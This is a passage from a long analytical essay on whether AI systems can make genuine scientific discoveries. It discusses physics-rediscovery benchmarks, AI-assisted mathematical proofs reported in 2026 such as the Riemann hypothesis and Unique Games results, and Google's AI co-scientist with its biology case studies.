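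The best models found the right explanation for about half of the worlds within five attempts. They did much better than the historical models, and leakage is less of a worry because the laws are unusual. But if all the worlds were equally hard, solving half of them within five attempts would mean a success rate of only about 13 per cent on each attempt. A scientist without an answer key would also have to tell which of the five explanations was right.

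OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quickly made excellent predictions by using flexible equations that could fit many kinds of motion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 revised its ideas as it went and found better explanations of the strangest worlds. The planetary model showed the same difference between predicting and explaining, but in this experiment one of the systems did a fair amount of both.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used a stricter test and got weaker results. Zhang tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving each 10 to 12 observations from an unfamiliar world, described in everyday language. Each model had to find the rules, write them in a usable form, predict what would happen in new situations and check its own work for mistakes. Each stage took place in a new session where the model saw only its earlier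 answers.

In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv*), so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. In 6 of 15 runs, models passed the stages that counted. They also passed in 6 of 15 runs in a world that followed Aristotle's physics. They passed in none of 15 runs in Decay World, which Zhang invented with unfamiliar laws in four areas.

The models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity in Decay World would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. In the *F* = *mv* world, a similar mistake would be to predict that an object pushed for twice as long travels four times as far instead of twice as far. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained a mistake, the model's review of its own work reported none.

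These slips matter for the relativity test, in which a model has to give up universal time and not bring it back halfway through a calculation. But passing wouldn't equal what Einstein did, because he had no assurance that an answer existed. Zhang chose observations that the right rules would explain, and *DiscoverPhysics* tells the model that there is a law to find.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a looser design. Its first scene is a room with three movable balls, a decorative grey tile and ordinary physics. Each of the next 14 scenes changes one law. The ordinary room is a useful control, because a model that reports a strange new law there has made it up. Historical tests rarely include such a check, since they cover only questions that led to discoveries.

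### What a fair test would need

The training text has to be free of later knowledge, and the people who compile it have to show that it is. They could plant a known number of modern documents in a copy of the collection and count how many their filter catches. They could also ask the finished model hundreds of questions about the years just after its cut-off, including some about facts that nobody could have deduced, such as the names of later presidents. Correct answers would give a rough idea of how much later knowledge had leaked in.

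The model also has to be good enough at physics for its failure to be informative. It should be able to solve the exam problems that physics students faced in 1900 before it is tested on relativity. Developers might partly make up for the shortage of old text with reinforcement learning on mathematics and on simulations of nineteenth-century physics, neither of which needs modern documents. The simulations would have to leave out relativistic effects, since these would give away the answer.

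Controlling the hints in a prompt is easier than removing them. An examiner could first ask only what is wrong with current physics, then name the problem of light and motion, then point to a particular experiment, and mention Einstein's lift thought experiment only at the end. This would measure how much help the model needed, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. Some prompts should concern puzzles that had mundane solutions, to test whether the model proposes a revolutionary theory every time.

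Examiners should decide how to grade before seeing any answers. For special relativity, they might require the model to reject universal time, derive the correct formula for time in a moving system and predict something measurable. Under rules like these, the remark about independent pulses would have earned little credit in a test of quantum theory. Examiners should also report every attempt, not only the best. Zhang fixed his predictions and criteria in advance, had two language models judge each answer and sent serious disagreements to a person. He found that judges reliable in one world were not necessarily reliable in another, so human checks remain important. Mullainathan wants the grading to cover a theory's simplicity and range as well as its predictions, which would count against a flexible formula that only fits the data.

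Careless grading can badly distort results even in ordinary physics. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found that only 12 were real physics errors by the models. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as much as 94 per cent. Judging a new theory is harder than marking an exam, and a grader could as easily reject a correct theory in unfamiliar notation as accept a vague one that sounds modern.

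A single discovery is also too small a sample. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general test of whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Using several breakthroughs would reduce the role of luck, and using later ones would provide more text for training. Researchers could even test a current model, with plenty of data and its full present ability, on discoveries made just after its training cut-off. These would be smaller discoveries, though, because physics has had nothing on the scale of relativity in the last few years.

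## What AI's mathematical discoveries show

Mathematics has recently had the large AI discoveries that physics lacks. In 2026 AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. No textbook contained the answers, so the models can't have just remembered them. These results are the strongest evidence against Hassabis's claim, but AI contributed much more to some of the four described here than to others.

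### An Erdős conjecture about distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found an arrangement in which this number grows slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The exact result is that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + ε) unit distances (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof.

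Erdős's arrangement is a square grid. It works because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways. Two grid points are √*m* apart when the horizontal gap *a* and the vertical gap *b* satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *m*. For example, *m* = 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, equals 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Counting both orders and all combinations of plus and minus signs, a point well inside a large grid has 32 others at a distance of √1,105. Shrinking the grid by that factor turns those distances into 1.

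The number 32 comes from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i*² = −1. Here some primes can be factored: 5 is (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), 13 is (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*) and 17 is (4 + *i*)(4 − *i*). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a number *a* + *bi* with *a*² + *b*² = 1,105. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose, and each gives four numbers, because multiplying by −1, *i* or −*i* changes a number's direction from zero but not its distance.

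Adding another prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours but requires a larger grid, because *n* must be at least about as large as *m*. Adding the prime 29 doubles the neighbours but multiplies the number of points needed by 29, and adding 37 doubles the neighbours again but multiplies the points by 37. Because this factor keeps rising with each doubling, the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

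OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called number fields. In a suitable system of degree 2*d* (the Gaussian integers have *d* = 1), a single prime can split into *d* pairs of factors, which gives 2^*d* choices. The proof uses a sequence of systems with ever larger *d* in which the same few primes go on splitting completely. Not every choice yields a usable number, but enough do, and the price of each doubling stops rising. If the number of points *n* grows like *C*^*d* and the number of neighbours like *c*^*d*, with *c* and *C* fixed and greater than 1, then

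neighbours per point ≈ *c*^*d* = *n*^(log *c* / log *C*)

This is a fixed power of *n*, which Erdős had thought impossible.

A number in such a system has *d* complex coordinates, too many for a plane. But the construction uses differences whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate, so projecting the points back into the plane, as the newsletter Natural20 describes, keeps the unit distances. The numbers also must not spread out too thinly as *d* grows. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to find sequences of systems that meet this condition.

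The improvement is small. The Decoder reports an estimate by Will Sawin of Princeton University that the number of pairs per point rises by roughly one per cent each time the number of points doubles. At that rate, doubling the number of pairs per point takes about 70 such steps, or some 10²¹ times as many points. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

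Experts mostly agree that the result drew on existing ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." The tools it used were decades old, though mathematicians had thought it far-fetched to use them on this problem. Mullainathan, whose team trained the model of planetary orbits, was more generous. He told *Science and Technology Daily* that the result was a real conceptual advance, because OpenAI's model introduced new, small-scale abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he added that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and made no sudden leap like Einstein's.

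The model applied tools from number theory to a problem in geometry, which is close to the borrowing between subjects that Hassabis admires in great scientists. But the two subjects were already connected, since Erdős's own grid relied on Gaussian integers.

### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many unknowns, each of which can take one of *k* values, and rules that each link two unknowns. A puzzle is a "unique game" if, under every rule, the value of one unknown leaves exactly one possible value for the other. When a perfect solution exists, it is easy to find by guessing one value, following the rules from there, and trying another value if the rules clash.

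Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when no solution obeys every rule. He proposed that, for any small δ and a large enough *k*, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some solution obeys at least a fraction 1 − δ of the rules from one in which no solution obeys more than a fraction δ. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as thousands of others for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture has practical consequences for problems such as Max Cut, in which the goal is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless every problem in NP has a fast method.

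OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. Proofs in this field usually encode each value as a string of bits, then test the string by reading only a few of them. A standard choice is the long code, which lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. With 10 possible values, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits. Much of the difficulty is in finding a code that exposes cheating even though the test tolerates some random errors, or noise.

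The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published the text messages she sent him as she read OpenAI's proof. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and unlike either the long code or the later short code. This is the clearest judgement by a specialist that an AI system has invented a new mathematical object.

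She gave this opinion within a day of the release, though, while using another AI model to understand a paper she found horribly written. She complained that it drew on earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results, and she still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code. Her view of the code's importance could easily change, but her view that it is new is less likely to, because she knows the codes that people in her field have used.

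Dor Minzer of MIT, who had studied related problems for seven years, was working on the same problem with his students Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's result on 11 September and hurried to publish his own. The group posted a 95-page paper three days later. According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they had constructed a new error-correcting code and used it to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. One consequence is that even when three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, finding such a colouring with any larger fixed number of colours is NP-hard. If the group's code counts as creative, there is little reason to deny that OpenAI's does too.

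### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. The version that Aaronson (2026) calls the easiest to understand, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, starts by assuming that each whole number *x* has a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the number expected on that assumption by not much more than √*n*. When *n* is a trillion, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, about 38,000 fewer than expected, and √*n* is a million.

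On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

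Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov wanted to limit the number of solutions, *N*. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution at least *m* times over, in the way that (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times over at *x* = 2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so

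*N* ≤ *D* / *m*

One can detect repeated zeros, or multiplicity, by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge about working with Claude. Alpöge says that, at his direction, they first combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting. He then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem, where "Claude began to leave me in awe". His example is the use of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one mathematical setting to another. Each lift could imitate one unit of multiplicity, and the question was how many to chain together. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested √*X*, or a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion.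 Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, though he added, "And yet, what else could it be?" He says there were tens of such moments.

Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he has an interest in its reputation, but he also had an interest in claiming the credit himself. In a passage reproduced in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he recalls secretly planning since his student days to attack the problem and trying to learn every tool it might need. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge's guidance was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that he steered the work in the right direction, but only an attempt without him could show whether Claude would have found the proof anyway.

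Some of the starting material came from another company's AI. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November with the full proof.

It is harder to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Terence Tao suggested in March 2026, as Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, that solving such a problem would probably take either a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. Zador writes that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to the deep search that let the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But Zador says he is not a mathematician, and he based his map of the proof on automatic analysis of text and Lean code. His comparison also fits poorly with Alpöge's account, in which an analogy with a simpler problem showed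 where to look.

### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

An ordinary sphere is the two-dimensional surface of a ball, and the four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a five-dimensional ball. Topologists consider two spaces the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth, with no creases or corners. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that every smooth space that is the same as the four-dimensional sphere by the first standard is also the same by the stricter one.

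In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing exotic spheres, which meet only the looser standard. The idea of an exotic sphere dated from 1956, when John Milnor found examples in seven dimensions, but nobody had known whether any existed in four.

Topologists prove that two spaces differ by calculating an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for both if the spaces match. One of OpenAI's two proofs uses invariants called lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined a few years earlier. The modules are built from surfaces inside the four-dimensional space. These surfaces end in loops on the boundaries of small balls, and each ball carries a label from Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots. According to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), the model built surfaces from pairs of parallel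 doughnut shapes facing in opposite directions, and showed that none of these surfaces is a combination of the others in the module. This was enough to distinguish the model's spheres from the standard one.

Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted that the lasagna proof follows a research programme Morrison had helped to develop. In that proof, therefore, humans had designed the detector and the AI produced spheres on which it worked. The other proof counts monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that a Lean checker accepted a proof for one counterexample.

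### Who contributed what

| Result | Who posed the problem | Where the approach came from | What the AI introduced | Who recognised its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's distance conjecture | Erdős, 1946 | The model, using Erdős's method and standard number theory | New sets of points | Mathematicians OpenAI consulted |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Khot, 2002 | The model, within an established style of proof | A new recursive code | Moshkovitz, on a first reading |
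| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge and Claude, following Stepanov | A chain of √*X* theta lifts, among other steps | Alpöge |
| Exotic spheres | Topologists, following Henri Poincaré | Morrison and colleagues' programme; monopole theory | The spheres | Morrison, among others |

Humans posed every problem in the table. Where each approach came from is less certain than the table suggests, because a model may draw on work its users don't know about. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the motion of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute this set off about outside mathematicians' unpublished research.

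The last column of the table covers only finished results. During the work, the systems also had to select which of their own partial ideas to develop, which is a small-scale form of taste. Following every idea equally would have used up their computing time long before they reached a proof. Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to the commentary on the Erdős result, told Scientific American that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". A system with that endurance needs less taste than a person does, because wrong turns set it back less.

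The successes are also a selected group. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown of OpenAI, discussing an earlier set of ten results, said the company had tried other major problems without success.

### Whether proving differs from inventing

Hassabis can reply that people posed the problems behind all four results, so solving them was not creativity in his sense. He already ranked deep conjectures above Millennium Prize solutions in July 2025, so he did not invent this reply to explain away recent proofs.

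But the reply would also exclude some of the most inventive work in the history of mathematics. Other people had asked which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written using arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois found the answer around 1830 by developing the idea of a group, a way of describing symmetry that mathematicians and physicists now use throughout their subjects. Although the question was not his, it would be wrong to call him merely a solver.

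His groups were a greater achievement than the answer because they turned out to be useful far beyond his problem. This suggests a test for the Unique Games code and the theta-lift chain. If other researchers use them to prove unrelated theorems, or to ask questions they couldn't ask before, the AI will have invented concepts as well as proofs. If each is used in one proof and then forgotten, it was an ingenious device. Both are too new for anyone to know.

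Hassabis could still distinguish inventing a concept for a proof from inventing a theory. A prover works toward a given statement, and a computer can check whether it has proved it. In this respect a prover resembles AlphaGo, which had legal moves and a clear result at the end, and its work belongs to the middle of his three levels. No existing program can check whether a new theory is worth having.

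The comparison with Go is imperfect, however, because a mathematician can define any kind of new object at any point, while a Go player can't introduce a new kind of stone. Lean can reject a faulty argument about a code, but it can't identify which code to invent. Zahavy argued that models do well in mathematics because its rules stay fixed. The rules of logic do stay fixed, but the Unique Games proof depended on an object that those rules did not supply.

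So the results weaken Hassabis's September 2025 version of the claim, that AI may prove a given statement but can't produce a new idea. The Unique Games code was a new idea, and so, by Alpöge's account, was the √*X* chain. The results weaken his Davos version much less, because there the test is a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory.

### Disproof by construction

Two of the four results each disprove a conjecture by producing an object it had ruled out. Disproving Erdős's conjecture required only one suitable family of point arrangements, while a proof would have had to cover every possible arrangement.

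Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions made from polynomials that move points in space. A number called the Jacobian determinant shows how much such a function stretches or squashes the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, another such function can always move every point back. Fable found a three-dimensional example that meets this condition but sends several points to the same place, so no function can move each of them back. Checking the formula, once it is found, takes only routine algebra.

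In another example, Quanta Magazine reports that a language model found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had sought since 1947. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes the first non-sofic groups, whose existence was a central open question in group theory. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a nine-dimensional counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture, which is about cutting shapes into smaller pieces.

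Construction comes closer than most proofs to what Hassabis means by invention, because it produces a new object that others can study. But the conjecture had already described that object. Mathematicians knew what an exotic four-dimensional sphere would be, just as biologists knew what a correct protein structure would be before AlphaFold. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted on the Erdős problem also thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically far richer than a counterexample, since such a proof would usually require insights that apply to other problems.

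Counterexamples show that AI systems can go against expert opinion. For decades most mathematicians who thought about unit distances believed Erdős's conjecture, so few spent years trying to disprove it. Matrix multiplication is a similar case. Its exponent, ω, measures how the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows with *n*. The school method takes about *n*³ steps, and many experts were confident that the true exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI's model proved in October that *n*^(9/4) is achievable and in November that nothing faster is. He had expected a lower bound of this kind to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP.

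Shalyt and colleagues worried that training would bias models towards whatever most experts find plausible. That bias evidently did not prevent these discoveries in mathematics, probably because a system can attempt both a proof and a disproof and keep whichever passes the check. Physics has no equally quick way to show that the experts are wrong.

### The Fields medallists on understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

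Proving a great theorem used to be a good proxy for understanding it. The person who proved it could almost always explain why it was true, and the methods then spread. With AI, a theorem can be proved before mathematicians understand why it is true. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. He said the argument was about 60,000 pages long, after first claiming more than 250,000 as a joke. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't pay its million-dollar prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

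The medallists agree with Hassabis that solving famous problems isn't the highest goal, but their complaint is different. Hassabis says AI can't originate deep ideas, while the medallists say solutions are worth less without understanding, which could be true even if the solutions are full of deep ideas. A long, unreadable proof might contain a concept as useful as Galois's groups, and nobody would know until someone extracted it. These proofs are hard to read, so it is unclear how inventive they are, but the difficulty isn't evidence that they lack invention.

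### Conjectures that machines have made

The most direct evidence on Hassabis's criterion would be a conjecture that an AI system proposed and mathematicians considered worth pursuing. Such conjectures have existed for decades. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM started from simple ideas about sets, arrived at prime numbers and restated Goldbach's conjecture. It also singled out numbers with unusually many divisors, which Ramanujan had studied. Critics objected that Lenat had chosen AM's starting ideas and decided which of its results were interesting.

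Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti went further in the 1980s. It compared different measurements of networks and proposed inequalities that held for every network in its collection. One was that, in any network where every point can be reached from every other, the average distance between two points is never greater than the size of the largest group of points with no direct links between them. In a chain of four points, for example, the average distance is about 1.7 and the largest such group has two points. The mathematician Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. Taken literally, Hassabis's remark that AI can't come up with a new conjecture had been false for more than 35 years when he made it, although this inequality is far less significant than the Riemann hypothesis.

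Hassabis himself co-authored a 2021 study in which DeepMind's researchers trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from several others. It predicted so well that mathematicians suspected a connection nobody had noticed. They turned the pattern the network had detected into a conjecture, found counterexamples, corrected the conjecture and proved the new version.

By 2026 language models were doing more of this work alone. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that algorithms sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human intervention. It judged some AI results to be as good as those in professional journals, but none to be a world-beating breakthrough. In a comparable case in theoretical physics, GPT-5.2 proposed a formula in February for interactions between gluons, the particles that hold quarks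 together, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Physicists had assumed for decades that these interactions could not occur. Researchers then verified the formula. The conjecture was new, but it answered a question about a process that physicists had already singled out.

The December papers on exotic spheres may be better evidence, because they go well beyond the original question. According to the papers, infinitely many exotic spheres exist, and removing a ball from some of them leaves a space that won't fit smoothly inside the standard sphere. If the model came up with these problems without prompting, it was posing good questions as well as answering them, though they are the natural next questions once exotic spheres are known to exist.

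None of these cases meets the standard Hassabis described to Fridman, a conjecture that someone like Tao would recognise as a deep question. The gap is striking given how many famous problems AI has solved, but AI companies have put far more effort into solving problems than into posing them, partly because computers can verify proofs but there is no way to certify that a question is good.

People can establish a conjecture's value by showing what would follow from it. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that certain polynomials always depend noticeably on at least one of their variables. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) gives the exact statement, which is that if a polynomial of degree *d* takes variables equal to 0 or 1, produces values between 0 and 1, and varies by more than a negligible amount, then some variable has an influence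 of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*. Other researchers cared about it because the two had proved that it would rule out a class of quantum speed-ups. An AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026. Such systems already derive consequences well, so they could in principle use the same method to find out which of their own conjectures matter.

Even then, recognition might be slow. When Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, he called it very probable, said he had made some fleeting attempts at a proof, and set the search aside because he did not need a proof for his immediate purpose. Its importance became clear only as later mathematicians found how much depended on it. One of the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October could contain a remark of similar depth that no one has noticed. Researchers could search more systematically by asking a model for conjectures and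 mixing them with unpublished ones by human mathematicians. Specialists who did not know the source of each conjecture would then choose which ones they would spend a year on.

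## What AI-generated research ideas show

Hypotheses in the laboratory sciences are usually much more modest than deep mathematical conjectures. For example, a hypothesis may be only that a certain gene produces a certain enzyme, which a laboratory can test within weeks. Machines have proposed such hypotheses for years. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) describes two laboratory robots, Adam and Eve, that were already choosing what to test next in 2008. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported that Adam had formed 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes produce 13 enzymes of unknown origin, and that its experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses.

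So, taken literally, Hassabis's remark that AI can't come up with a new hypothesis was as out of date as his remark about conjectures. But Adam looked only for genes to fill the gaps in a model of yeast metabolism that people had built. Newer systems start from the scientific literature and a question in ordinary language, which gives them far more room to propose something unexpected.

### How the AI co-scientist works

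Google's AI co-scientist is a group of AI agents, all built on the company's Gemini model, that turns a scientist's research goal into a ranked list of hypotheses. Hassabis is one of its named contributors. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes what each agent does. A generation agent proposes ideas from the literature, and a proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search covers a wider range of ideas. A reflection agent criticises each idea as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then runs a tournament of simulated scientific debates, each about which of two ideas is better. An evolution agent combines and rewrites the leading ideas, and a meta-review agent draws lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal. The system spends most of its computing time checking ideas against papers and databases.

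The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If two ideas have ratings *A* and *B*, the expected chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

An idea rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. After each debate the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win earns more. With 32 points at stake, the higher-rated idea would gain about 8 by winning and lose about 24 by losing.

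Google DeepMind compares the tournament to the methods behind AlphaGo, but the tournament has no equivalent of the rules of Go to determine who has won. Gemini judges debates about ideas that Gemini also wrote, so a high rating reflects Gemini's own judgment. The developers checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is some reassurance, though judging answers to such questions is very different from judging untested hypotheses.

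### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

The developers first asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists reviewed its suggestions and chose some to test on leukaemia cells. One was KIRA6, a compound that, as far as the team knew, had not been tested against this disease before. The team's 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, reports that KIRA6 halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 13 nanomolar, but that the same effect in two other lines required 517 and 817 nanomolar.

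This hypothesis was new and the experiment supported it, but it was a small one, because many substances kill cancer cells in a dish and few become treatments. Working out how much the system's judgement contributed would require knowing the success rate of drugs that researchers picked by a simpler method.

The second test concerned liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows chronic liver disease. The Stanford researcher Gary Peltz asked the co-scientist for targets among the proteins that control which genes are active. It suggested three classes of protein, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, describes this effect as significant. Drugs against two targets that Peltz had chosen himself did not help. Three suggestions from the system and two from Peltz are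 far too few to show that it chooses better than an expert, and Peltz had already narrowed the search to one type of mechanism. Steven O'Reilly, a biologist at the company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the effect of such drugs on scarring was well established.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends reading results like these narrowly, as showing that the system generated candidates under expert guidance and that laboratory tests supported them. The same reading fits Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common form of blindness. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results. It also suggested follow-up studies, which, according to Nature Asia (2026), identified possible new drug targets. The treatments still need preclinical and clinical trials.

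### How genes spread between bacteria

The co-scientist's best-known result concerns a question about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had already answered the question but had not published their answer. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium. The tail determines which bacteria the phage can infect, usually a narrow range.

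Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. These produce their own heads and pack themselves inside, but produce no tails. Biologists had found them in many species of bacteria and could not explain how they moved between them.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés explains why the answer took his laboratory years. He and his colleagues had assumed that particles leave an infected cell with head and tail already joined. In some experiments a cf-PICI copied itself and filled plenty of heads but never reached a new cell, which they attributed to a poor choice of recipient bacteria. Then a student deleted the six phages dormant in one strain, one at a time. One deletion stopped the transfer even though the cf-PICI went on copying itself. The team realised that one phage could set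 off the process while another supplied the tails. The heads leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside, from whatever phages are around. Each kind of tail lets the cf-PICI enter different bacteria.

Costa's laboratory had been testing the co-scientist on another problem, and Penadés took the chance to ask it a question whose answer he knew. The team had kept the work secret because of a patent application, so the answer was not in the training data. After two days the system returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages. It also recommended studying the adapter and the connector, two proteins that the team already knew determined which tails a head could join.

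*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the May 2026 *Nature* paper on the system, reports that the system's proposal "precisely matched the primary discovery" of the experimental study. Penadés says the system got the final picture right but left out much of what was new in his paper, including that heads leave the cell without tails. When the team asked the system how its proposal could work, given the way these particles form, he thought the reply was "crap".

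The team had also published a good part of the answer. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), with Penadés as an author, had described cf-PICIs two years earlier, so the team already knew that they take only tails from phages. *New Scientist* reported that the co-scientist had received this paper along with the question. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

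Given that paper, only a short step remains. These elements take tails from phages, tails determine which species a particle can enter, and the elements occur in many species, so they probably take many kinds of tail. Penadés says the answer is obvious once somebody has said it. But he and his colleagues had all the same facts, knew them better than anyone, and missed the answer for years. He also says that other AI models given the same prompt failed to find it.

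Penadés thinks the system succeeded because it did not share his assumption about complete particles. He is probably right, but this also means the system never had to overcome that assumption. An expert who proposed many kinds of tail would have had to explain how a head made in one species could meet a tail from another. The co-scientist did not raise this difficulty and could not deal with it when asked. Its ignorance of the difficulty helped it reach the right answer, much as newcomers to a field sometimes suggest ideas that specialists have ruled out.

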